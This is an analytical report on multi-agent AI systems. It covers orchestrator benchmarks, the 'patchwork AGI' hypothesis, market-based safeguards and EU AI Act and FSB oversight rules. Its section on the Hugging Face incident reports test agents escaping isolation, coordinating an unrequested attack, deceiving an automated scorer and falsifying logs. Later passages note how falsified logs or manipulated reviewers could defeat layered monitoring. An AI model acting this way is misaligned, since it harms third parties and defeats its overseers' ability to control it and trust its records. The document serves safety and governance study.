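| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting items in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Routine business software | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |

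The 80.8% gain in financial analysis was a rise in the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial questions are easy to divide, since one agent can read filings while another follows the news. But independent agents with no coordination also gained 57%, so most of the benefit came from having several agents search at once. The orchestrator did only about two percentage points better than the team of equals.

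Crafting is the opposite case, because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall in the game Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the item. An orchestrator assigned one worker to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although only the third job was necessary. The independent agents had the 70.0% loss, but every kind of team did much worse than one agent, and the orchestrator halved the success rate.

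Across all six benchmarks, the average success rate was 46.6% for single agents, 47.7% for teams of equals, 46.3% for central teams and 45.2% for hybrids. Only the independent teams did clearly worse, at 37.0%. On these figures, adding an orchestrator for an unknown mixture of tasks would make almost no difference to the success rate and would cost a good deal more.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that coordination hurts performance especially when a task needs many tools. Their averages only weakly support this. Teams did about as well as a single agent on the business software tasks, which had the most tools (16), while crafting needed only four.

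### How equal the budgets were

A team might do better only because it does more work, so Kim and colleagues tried to give every structure the same amount of computing. They state that all systems had the same allowance of reasoning tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes), averaging 4,800 per attempt.

Other figures in the study cast doubt on this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps on a task, while three workers under an orchestrator could take 45 between them. On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns and the orchestrated team took 27.7. Their success rates were almost the same, but the single agent had three times as many successes per token, which would be impossible if both had used the same total number of tokens.

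If the teams did use more resources, some of their advantage in financial analysis may have come from the extra work. Their failure at crafting would then be even more striking, because they did worse despite using more.

### The single-agent ceiling

According to Kim and colleagues, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, the benefit of adding agents no longer outweighs the overhead of coordinating them, because there is less room for improvement. When GPT-5 nano tried to fix software faults, it succeeded on 5% of tasks alone and 35% in a centrally coordinated team. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%. With only 20 tasks each, these scores have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and a model that was unlucky when it worked alone would look better in a team. But the pattern was fairly consistent, and the 45% rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations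 of model and benchmark that the researchers checked.

An orchestrator doesn't always help when a single agent scores below 45%. Single agents scored 32% on web research and 34% on command-line work, but central coordination didn't improve the web research and made the command-line work worse. The ceiling also doesn't explain the collapse at crafting, because single agents scored almost as high at fixing software, where the central team lost only 3%. The strict order of the crafting steps must account for most of the difference.

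The 45% figure is uncertain. Kim and colleagues derived it by dividing one coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236, in an equation fitted to all 260 results. The smaller coefficient can't be distinguished from zero. Results on the same benchmark also resemble each other, so the 260 results amount to far fewer than 260 independent tests. When the researchers allowed for this, the coefficient that represents the ceiling was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They present a different coefficient, which stayed significant, as confirmation of the ceiling, but it is positive and mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

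It is still reasonable to expect falling returns, given the individual results. The 45% figure is a reason to test a single agent first, but it is not a precise threshold for removing the orchestrator.

### Errors in the traces and errors in the answers

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for teams of equals, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for central coordination. The researchers estimated these figures from the tokens in execution traces, the step-by-step records of each attempt. The figures measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many final answers were wrong.

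Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, independent teams on 63.0%, or 1.18 times as often, and central teams on 53.7%, almost the same as a single agent. The 17.2-fold amplification can't refer to wrong final answers, because 17.2 times the single-agent failure rate would be more than 900%. Kim and colleagues put amplification in final results at about 1.1 to 1.3.

The orchestrator provides a useful check because it can catch a contradiction before it reaches the answer, whereas a program that joins outputs end to end passes on every mistake. It cut failures by about 15% compared with independent agents, so the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 do not mean that an orchestrator makes a team four times as reliable.

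### Predicting the best structure

The fitted equation has 20 coefficients, which cover the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explained 37.3% of the variation in success (an R-squared of 0.373) on results that the researchers had held back. A simpler equation with four coefficients, based on ability, tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

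Yet the full equation picked the best structure for 87% of the held-back cases. Random choice would be right for 20%, and a prediction based only on the model's ability was right for 54%. The two results are compatible because choosing the best structure only requires ranking the structures correctly. Suppose the equation predicts 50% for a central team and 40% for a single agent, and they actually score 30% and 20%. Both predictions are 20 points too high, but the equation still picks the better structure.

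The 87% comes from the same six benchmarks that the researchers used to fit the equation. When they left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted success rates on it poorly. The 87% is therefore useful mainly for work similar to those benchmarks.

The equation also failed to predict the best structure for newer models. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on web research. For all three, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, scoring 56%. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and either a central team or a team of equals did best for each model, scoring 48% to 50%.

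The idea of falling returns held up better than the equation. GPT-5.2 improved only from 45% alone to 48% in its best team, while one Gemini model rose from 36% to 50% and the other from 34% to 48%. As models improve, single agents will score above the ceiling, if it is real, on more of today's tasks, and those tasks will no longer need an orchestrator. People will probably also give the models harder tasks, on which a single agent will again score low.

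### What extra tokens buy

According to Santos, Anthropic reported that its system of an orchestrator and subagents did better at research than a single Claude Opus 4 agent, scoring 90.2% higher on an internal benchmark. The system used about 15 times as many tokens, though neither Santos nor Kim and colleagues make clear whether the comparison is with that single agent or with an ordinary chat. Anthropic was testing its own product on its own benchmark, and the result doesn't show how well one agent would have done with as many tokens.

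The number of turns grows faster than the size of the team. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the turns that *n* agents take, 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, which gives about 69 for six agents and 157 for ten, compared with the single agent's 7.2. They conclude that under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for its own reasoning. This limit isn't universal, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with a team of seven in one of their tests.

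Santos's August 2026 pilot tried to separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of spending more on it. The task was to work out value-added tax (VAT) on sales between countries. An agent had to classify the goods, decide which country's rules applied, look up the rate, check for exemptions and decide whether the buyer had to account for the tax instead of the seller. Santos wrote a program that gave the right answer for each of 40 invented cases, then ran every arrangement five times on each case.

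The orchestrator here was also a program with no language model. Because the order of the five decisions was known in advance, the program could send them out, check the form of each result and request another attempt when a check failed.

| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens per case | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no orchestrator | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| Orchestrator and one worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
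| Orchestrator and two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Orchestrator and three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Orchestrator and five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

Results were best with two or three workers. With five, 39 of the 46 wrong answers came from the last decision, when one worker had to reconcile what the others had sent. With one worker, many of the mistakes began earlier, in the choice of country.

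Santos then gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples, so that it used nearly as many tokens as the two-worker team. It got 76.5% right, still 6.5 percentage points behind the team. With so few cases, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 points ahead. Santos therefore reported, following a rule fixed before the results, that the larger token budget could explain the team's advantage. None of the pilot's four main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

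To test breakdowns, Santos made a worker time out so that the orchestrator had to restart it. The one-worker arrangement then got 88.0% right, more than any team in the main test, while using nearly three times its usual number of tokens. This is another hint that the number of tokens matters. Using more of them on one worker may sometimes help as much as dividing the job, though a longer prompt did almost nothing for the agent without an orchestrator.

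### When the orchestrator is at fault

To study why orchestrated teams fail, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (*Recognize Your Orchestrator*, June 2026) built four systems with GPT-4o as the orchestrator, for research reports, programming, web browsing and answering questions from documents. They classified the failures by hand and attributed an average of 67.7% to the orchestrator, which planned badly or sent tasks to the wrong worker, and 32.3% to the workers, which mainly misused tools. The orchestrator often lost track of what the team had done, so it repeated steps or stopped too early.

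These shares partly depend on how the researchers assigned blame. If a worker returns a useless web page, the orchestrator must replan, and any mistake in the new plan is counted as the orchestrator's. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the orchestrator's share look larger.

Another of their experiments supports the caution. They used entropy to measure the orchestrator's uncertainty about which worker to call next: H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of choosing each worker. With seven workers, H is zero if the choice is certain and about 2.8 if all seven are equally likely. The researchers fitted a curve to the way H rose and fell during a task. When they replaced the workers' reports with correct ones, the curve's parameter for the size of the swings fell from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty seems to have come from its workers' reports. The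 curve is weak evidence for the physics-inspired theory behind it, because it has six adjustable parameters and the main fits cover only six steps.

Kim and colleagues' tests with mixed teams also suggest that workers matter a great deal. On web research, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did slightly better than weak workers under a strong one:

| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
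|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

A weak orchestrator could still hurt performance considerably. A team with GPT-5 in every role scored 34%, and replacing only the orchestrator with GPT-5 nano lowered the score by 13 percentage points. The equivalent change in the Claude team lowered its score by one point. Drexler's concern that a weak orchestrator could direct very capable systems is therefore realistic for some combinations of models and much less so for others.

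More reasoning by the orchestrator doesn't necessarily help. Zhu and colleagues tested many models as orchestrators on 679 generated tasks. GPT-5 got 25.1% of individual steps right with high reasoning effort and 30.2% with low effort, which also used about 69% fewer tokens. Qwen3-Max improved from about 30% to 41% when the researchers turned its reasoning off. They suggest that a model's own long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. The reasoning comparison covers only two model families, and the workers ran on the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so a newer team might behave differently.

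### Office tasks and physical systems

These experiments used office tasks, software tasks and a game. The workers were often copies of one model with different instructions, and even the mixed teams contained only language models. None of the experiments measured how well an orchestrator would direct specialised controllers of physical systems, such as those that keep a furnace at temperature or clear a blocked junction.

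The comparison with a single agent may not make sense for specialised systems. In Kim and colleagues' tests, one copy of a model could attempt the whole task, so using a team was worthwhile only if the results justified the extra computation. But a boiler controller can't time traffic signals, so unless a general model takes over both jobs, there is no single agent to use instead of coordinating the two systems.

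The orchestrator's job also differs from that of a supervisor over existing systems. In financial analysis, the orchestrator divided the work itself, and it did best because the parts hardly affected each other. A supervisor over traffic signals starts with units that already exist, and it is most useful where they interfere with each other. Good results on divisible research tasks are therefore weak evidence that a supervisor can manage tight coupling. The crafting results are closer to that problem and are discouraging, but they involved coupling between steps of one short job rather than between machines running at the same time.

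Santos's arrangements took 12 to 18 seconds per case, which also limits how far the results could apply to plant control. An orchestrator that slow could set targets for a plant, as Rosenthal's agent did, but couldn't replace the controllers below it. A language-model team can also discard a failed search and try again, but a controller can't undo the overheating of a batch of chemicals.

### Reading an orchestrator's records

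An orchestrated team records its instructions and reports in ordinary language, which is easier to read than the numbers inside a neural network, but the record is long. A central team takes about 28 turns per answer. If a reviewer needs a minute for each turn, checking one answer takes about half an hour, and checking a hundred takes more than a working week.

The mistake may also become visible far from where it was made. Qi and colleagues describe how a false fact or a message sent to the wrong agent can pass through several rounds and cause further failures, until the original cause is hard to find. In the retailer example, a reviewer who reads only the orchestrator's record would find two accurate figures and a correct subtraction. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to open the sources and compare the dates.

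Automatic checks catch some errors but can pass wrong answers. In Santos's pilot, a program checked that every decision had the right form, cited a rule and agreed with that rule. The single agent passed these checks in all 200 of its runs, but 49 of its answers were wrong. Santos also planted false records with the correct format and a plausible citation. They reduced accuracy in every arrangement, most of all where the work was most finely divided.

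Santos's orchestrator, like the selector in the dairy barn, followed fixed rules that an engineer could test in advance. A language-model orchestrator is harder to review because it can write a new plan for each question, and the reviewer has to check that plan as well as the answer.

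## The hypothesis that general intelligence emerges from networks of specialised agents

The teams in those experiments were small, and researchers chose their members. On the open internet, agents from many makers could find and hire one another without anyone choosing the team. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in such a network. It calls this a "patchwork AGI". No single agent could do every task, but the network could, because each agent would pass the work it does badly to another that does it well.

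The five researchers, all at Google DeepMind, think this possibility leaves a gap in AI safety. A company that trains one powerful model can test it and hold it back if the results are alarming. But if a dangerous ability appears only when one firm's search agent starts working with another firm's coding agent, neither firm has the whole system, so neither can test it or hold it back.

Tomašev and colleagues worry less about networks built on purpose, because the builder can add safeguards. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue mathematically for building such networks, and claim that orchestrated specialists are needed to master the full range of real tasks. Tomašev and colleagues claim only that a patchwork may come first, and that it could form without anyone intending it.

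### Why cheap specialists would multiply

Tomašev and colleagues expect the most capable models to be too expensive for most jobs. Suppose a firm has 1,000 invoices to check. A leading general model does the job for $500 and gets 980 right, while a small specialised model does it for $50 and gets 950 right. The general model costs $450 more and avoids 30 mistakes, so it is worth buying only if each mistake would cost the firm more than $15. They add that specialised models might stay slightly cheaper even if the price of general models fell a long way.

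Agents also specialise because of their scaffolding, the surrounding program that gives a model tools and takes it through a series of steps. Scaffolding designed for tax returns can make an agent better at tax and worse at other tasks.

This argument explains why there would be many specialists better than it explains why they would add up to general intelligence. Businesses build agents for tasks that many customers will pay for, but people also regularly do odd jobs for which there is hardly any market. Drexler proposed handling these with a service that develops new services. Tomašev and colleagues rely more on agents breaking an unfamiliar task into familiar ones. Each handover adds overhead, however, and Kim and colleagues found in experiments that coordination can cancel out the benefit of using a team of agents.

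The hypothesis also claims that networks of specialised agents will reach general intelligence before any single agent does, and single agents have improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not yet complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If a single agent gets there first, the hypothesis will be wrong about the order, but general agents could still form networks that need watching.

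### Shared protocols

Specialists can't combine their skills unless they can communicate. If 100 agents each needed a custom connection to every other, developers would have to build 4,950 connections. With a shared standard, they would only have to give each agent the same interface. Existing standards include the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and which connects AI systems to tools and data sources, and Google Cloud's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents communicate with one another.

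Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may do as much to produce general capability as improvements in the agents. As long as connecting agents is expensive, the network will stay sparse. If the cost falls nearly to zero, the network could grow faster than anybody can build safeguards. Rapid growth could still follow a slow start. When factories adopted electricity, and later when offices adopted computers, businesses spent heavily on reorganising, and measured productivity dipped before it rose.

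### Four agents and a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate collective ability with an example in which four agents produce a financial report. Agent A orchestrates the work. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

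None of the four agents could have produced the report alone, partly because Agent B wasn't allowed to run code and Agent D had no search tool. An agent with all the tools might have managed by itself, as the single agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments sometimes did on similar questions. A network can therefore have an ability that its members lack simply because its designers divided the tools among them.

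### Two routes to general capability

A network of specialists could become generally capable when it gets a better orchestrator. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step goes to the wrong agent. Even if the specialists never make a mistake, an orchestrator that chooses correctly 80% of the time will finish about 11% of such jobs, while one that chooses correctly 98% of the time will finish about 82%. Because of jumps like this, which the specialists' makers would not see in their own systems, Tomašev and colleagues think the transition could be sudden. They add that an automated process, rather than a person, might introduce the new orchestrator.

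The other route needs no orchestrator. Agents could look one another up in a directory and ask for or buy help. For example, a translation agent that receives a scanned contract might hire a document reader, which might in turn hire an agent to check the arithmetic. Each agent deals only with its immediate partners, and none has a plan of the whole job. The network could also hire people for narrow or physical tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still call such a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the objectives.

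If the first route is right, AI will begin as separate specialised systems and later come under a supervisor. Firms adopt the specialists because they are cheap, then give them standard interfaces so that customers can use them easily. Those interfaces also let a supervisor direct the specialists without anyone rebuilding them. Predictions that AI will stay specialised and predictions that a supervisor will emerge could therefore each be right for different years.

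But an orchestrator can direct only the agents that accept its requests. A city's signal system might share traffic data with it without letting it change the lights. The utility and the factory would also have to decide what to allow. The supervised stage might therefore consist of many rival orchestrators, each directing an agent for one job. Even with cheap specialists available, permanent control over all three systems would still require their owners' consent or some authority over them.

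### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together, without being asked to, to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

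The agents started as equals, but one began assigning work to the others. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some recipients passed parts of their work on to other agents. The investigators checked the records of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that began with this one. An agent in a network with no orchestrator can evidently become one, so the two routes may be hard to tell apart in practice.

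The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without instructions and despite attempts to separate them, but much weaker evidence for a patchwork AGI. METR says the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, but the agents' work centred on deceiving an automated scorer. Many of them also had the same goal, whereas agents in a market would have different owners with competing interests.

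The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted the investigation to the week of the attack. Three researchers spent six days on the company's premises and relied heavily on AI to read the records. METR's chief scientist told the newspaper that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

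### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

Researchers can't give a standard test to a network whose members keep changing, so Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its agents can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete, and how often new partnerships lead to new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate, to find stable and busy groups that might be turning into "intelligence cores". Because general intelligence could emerge gradually, they recommend watching the trend as well as setting thresholds.

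They don't say how many fields would be enough. Their main criterion also needs a better comparison, since the four-agent report would meet it for that one task. Suppose a network solves 60 of 100 tasks and no member solves more than 20. If one member could solve 55 when given all the network's tools and the same budget, coordination adds only five tasks rather than 40 or more. A monitor would have to repeat this comparison as agents joined and left.

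### A model in which better communication is enough

Puelma Touzel (2026) argues in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* that testing agents one at a time could miss the transition. The paper, published in September, presents a mathematical model and computer simulations but no data from working AI agents.

In the model, agents meet in pairs, and each decides whether to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Two coding agents working on the same file face a similar choice. They get in each other's way if both edit it, and do best if one edits while the other reviews. Without a rule for who goes, self-interested agents settle into choosing at random and average 2.5, compared with 4 when they have agreed roles.

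Each agent carries a slowly fading record of its past choices, and when two agents meet, each gets a blurred view of how their records compare. The one that has gone more often goes again, and the other defers. These choices enter the records, which makes the difference clearer next time. Whether roles last depends on a number called the loop gain. It is the product of four things:

- how strongly choices affect the record, compared with how fast it fades
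- how well agents interpret what they see
- how clear the view is, and how the platform pairs the agents
- how strong the conventions are that link records to roles

Differences between agents fade if the gain is below 1 and grow into lasting roles if it is above 1. Suppose the gain is 0.8 and the platform's operator reduces the noise in the agents' view of each other by a third. The gain rises to 1.2, and roles appear across the population. The agents are no more capable than before, so testing them individually would give the same results before and after the change. Better communication has limits, though, because agents that are too poor at interpreting signals never form lasting roles, however well the platform pairs them.

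Puelma Touzel also finds a possible warning sign in the variation among the agents' records, which is proportional to 1/(1 − gain) below the threshold. At a gain of 0.5, the variation is twice what random noise alone would produce, and at 0.9 it is ten times. A monitor could measure this before any roles appear, but only if it has access to the platform's data and conditions change slowly. When the conventions are all equally strong, every role appears at once.

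The model assumes that agents present their records truthfully and follow the same simple rule. More importantly, it explains how roles arise, and roles alone fall far short of general intelligence. A group with a reliable editor and reviewer may still be unable to do most human jobs. Puelma Touzel interprets the population with lasting roles as the collective in the patchwork hypothesis, but the mathematics can't confirm this. The model does give a good reason to retest the whole network after a change to its communications, even if every agent in it has already passed.

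### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose putting agents in a specially designed market and surrounding it with other protections. They don't expect any single measure to be enough.

| Layer | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | The rules for trade between agents | Identities tied to legal owners, fees for harm, deposits, automatic pauses |
| Baseline safety | Each agent, before and after it enters | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, local containment |
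| Monitoring | The network while it runs | Searches for intelligence cores, trained human overseers, simulated attacks |
| Regulation | The market from outside | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated computing power |

The market is meant to coordinate the agents as well as restrain them, since prices can make an agent take account of the harm it causes others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing text slows down everyone's searches, so it would pay a high fee, while one that adds new, verifiable information would pay little. Agents would also leave a deposit before accepting risky work, which they would lose if caught cheating. If an agent could gain 50 by cheating and overseers catch one cheat in five, the deposit has to be more than 250 to make cheating unprofitable.

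Competition could undermine these rules, because safety checks take time and money, and customers may choose the cheaper, less careful agent. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more. They concede that this is difficult when nobody can estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated several of these measures in populations of five to ten mostly scripted agents. The total benefit was more than 40% lower under strict rules than in the baseline, and the accepted deals were no safer. However, the two scenarios also differed in their mix of agents and their payoffs, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the rules.

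The simulation also shows how a charge for harm can fail. For example, a deal might have a 60% chance of success, which earns the pair of agents 2, while failure costs them 1 and does 2 of harm to others. On average the pair gains 0.8, or 0.4 each, and others suffer 0.8. If each agent is charged for the full harm, its average result falls from 0.4 to −0.4. The charge can therefore be too high, since the pair pays 1.6 for 0.8 of harm. An agent that responds to incentives would refuse the deal, but a scripted one still accepts it, so the money is lost and the harm stays the same. When Aiersilan and Savitt raised this charge, the total benefit fell from 262 to −67 and the deals became no safer. They report that the charge works better when agents can adapt, so these results are a warning about badly set charges rather than a case against markets.

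Four layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If all four depend on the same activity log, an agent that falsifies the log could get past all of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. This concern is realistic because METR found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the Hugging Face agents' records it evaluated. Tomašev and colleagues want a tamper-resistant log for this reason, but such a log only preserves what agents or their tools write in it, including false entries.

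### Insulation and commercial use

The market's first protection is meant to be insulation from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. But an agent that plans deliveries is useful only if lorries follow its routes. Tomašev and colleagues call this conflict between safety and usefulness the leakage problem. As a compromise, they suggest a partly open market in which every channel to the outside has a monitored gate and people approve consequential actions.

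Human approval would be expensive at commercial scale, since agents can propose actions much faster than people can check them. A rival market that approved actions automatically would be cheaper and faster. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that human approval may be insufficient, and that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

Full insulation is therefore unlikely to survive commercial use. The protocols that make agents useful to one another also connect them to outside tools and data, and each connection must be secured. OpenAI's agents escaped even from a test environment, where the company had no paying customers to satisfy. Insulation is more likely to work around particular equipment. A chemical plant can accept a proposed setpoint from an outside agent, check it against fixed limits and refuse everything else, whatever happens in the rest of the market.

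### Who runs the market

A market of AI agents needs someone to register the agents, set the fees, hold the deposits and decide when to pause trading. An operator with these powers is a supervisor, even if it never assigns a task and leaves most decisions to the agents. It can veto an agent's actions by freezing the agent's account, and set targets by limiting how much computing power each agent uses. If it also rewards agents for following principles it has chosen, it begins to influence their goals.

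Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could capture the operator and use its safeguards to do harm. Even an honest operator may have poor incentives. Puelma Touzel points out that the operator profits when agents coordinate well, while others bear much of the harm from an undetected transition. In one of the model's examples, changing the platform to make the transition easier to monitor removed about 40% of the efficiency gained from coordination.

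One response is to divide the operator's powers. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, would have separate bodies write the rules, carry out the work and judge the results. The paper is an unreviewed proposal from a foundation promoting its own system and digital token, and it does not prove that the separation would hold. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes setting out the constraints on agents in a "governance graph". According to Aiersilan and Savitt, work on this approach found that enforcing such rules by a fixed procedure prevented collusion much better than writing them into the agents' prompts. People would still have to decide who may change the graph.

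Another response is to have no central platform. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) describes agents that run on personal devices and other independent computers and cooperate through peer-to-peer protocols. This removes the risk of a central operator being captured, but it also means that no one can pause the whole market in an emergency. Fixed rules inside each agent could replace some of the operator's work, provided owners install them and don't remove them to gain an advantage.

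If there is an operator, outsiders need a way to check it. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with power to investigate and intervene. They also want to keep the triggers for intervention secret, so that agents can't stay just below them. But then an agent's owner couldn't tell whether the operator had frozen the agent for a good reason or to help a competitor. An independent auditor would need access to the secret triggers, the original logs and the operator's decisions.

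## Who is answerable: European AI law and financial guidance applied to both structures

An auditor can inspect an operator's logs and decisions only if a law or contract gives it the right to. In Europe, the main such law for AI in city infrastructure is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The newest international guidance on AI in banks and other financial firms comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The Act is binding and carries fines, while the FSB's guidance is advisory. Both deal mainly with one system or one firm at a time, so they are hard to apply when several systems cause harm together.

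A European city could use either structure. In the supervised version, the city has bought a supervisory AI from one company, and the AI sets targets for the traffic signals, the local power network and the water pumps. In the separate version, one supplier has sold a system to the city's roads department, another to the power company and a third to the water company, and no system directs the others.

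### Dry taps without a faulty system

In the separate version, a power line can carry 100 megawatts. Homes and businesses draw 96 and the water pumps draw 3. The water company has agreed to let the power system switch off the pumps for half an hour at a time, because the company's tanks hold several hours' supply.

On a hot evening, homes and businesses draw 98 megawatts. The pumps bring the total to 101, so the power system switches them off. Half an hour later, demand from homes and businesses has fallen to 96 and the pumps restart. The water system follows a rule to refill its tanks as fast as possible, so it runs the pumps at double speed and draws 6 megawatts. The total is now 102, and the power system switches the pumps off again. If homes and businesses keep drawing 96, this repeats until the tanks are empty, even though both systems are working as designed.

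A supervisor over both services could prevent this, but so could a rule that pumps restart at normal speed after a cut, since 96 plus 3 is only 99. It is harder to say who had a duty to find the problem before the taps ran dry.

### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI meant to serve as a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The second part could cover a program that schedules water pumps only to save money, because its failure could leave a hospital without water.

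The Act's introductory notes, which help courts interpret it, are narrower. They describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or the people and property around it, but aren't needed for it to function. One example they give is a system that monitors water pressure. On this reading, neither the pump scheduler nor a supervisor that only makes the city more efficient is a safety component.

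The difference matters most when the systems are separate. The power system clearly has a safety function, because it cuts demand to protect the line, but the water company's scheduler may not have one. In that case, only the power system's supplier has the duties that come with a high-risk system, even though the danger depends on both systems. A supervisor that can cut demand should count as high-risk whatever else it does, so its pump schedule would come under the same duties.

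None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Where AI is a safety component of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a lift, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The 2024 text also exempts systems already on the market until their designs change significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest. A city that buys a supervisor early could therefore run it for several years before the duties apply.

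### Providers, deployers and the stop button

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, make it keep logs and write instructions for its use. For infrastructure, the provider, not an outside body, checks that the system meets these requirements. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system becomes dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and warn the provider.

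The EU AI Act makes both the provider and the deployer responsible for human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, avoid trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action a system takes in infrastructure.

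In the supervised city, one button can stop the supervisor, but pressing it is safe only if the signals and pumps can run without the supervisor. The separate city has three control rooms with a button in each. An engineer at the water company could end the cycle of cuts by taking over the pumps and running them at normal speed. But the engineer would first have to notice the cycle, and the water company's screens might show only a series of power cuts.

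The city can also become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. This happens if it sets up a general-purpose language model to control safety functions in the power network, because doing so changes the model's intended purpose. A city that builds its own orchestrator to avoid paying for a commercial supervisor may therefore take on all the duties that would otherwise fall to the seller.

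### How far the Act reaches interactions

The Act does address interaction between AI systems. Providers must plan for foreseeable misuse, including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors arising from such interaction. Once a system is in use, its provider must monitor it and, "where relevant", analyse its interaction with other AI systems.

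If an authority finds that a high-risk system endangers health or safety despite complying with every requirement, it must require the company responsible to remove the danger. This power comes closest to covering the dry taps, but it applies to one system at a time. The authority could order a change to the power system, perhaps a longer wait before it cuts power to the same pumps again. But if the pump scheduler isn't high-risk, this power doesn't let the authority order the simpler remedy of refilling the tanks more slowly.

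Providers must also report serious incidents involving their high-risk systems to the authorities, within at most two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. But the power supplier's logs would show a series of correct cuts and the water supplier's a series of correct refills, so each supplier could honestly conclude that its own system hadn't caused the incident.

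The supervised version has a legal advantage here. The cuts and refills are both inside one product, so the Act makes its provider clearly responsible for checking for bad combinations of them during ordinary testing, though the provider may still miss them.

Compensation comes under other laws. For products sold after 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product-liability rules treat software as a product and require courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim all of it from any one of them. A court would still have to find at least one product defective, which is difficult when two systems each worked as intended.

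### When an agent has to ask a person

The FSB's guidance gives more detail on when a person should approve an action. The final version, published on 15 October 2026, contains 12 practices for financial firms that use AI. As InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains, the guidance bases the level of human oversight on how important and risky a use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is.

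CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version of the guidance says more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. The guidance also says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

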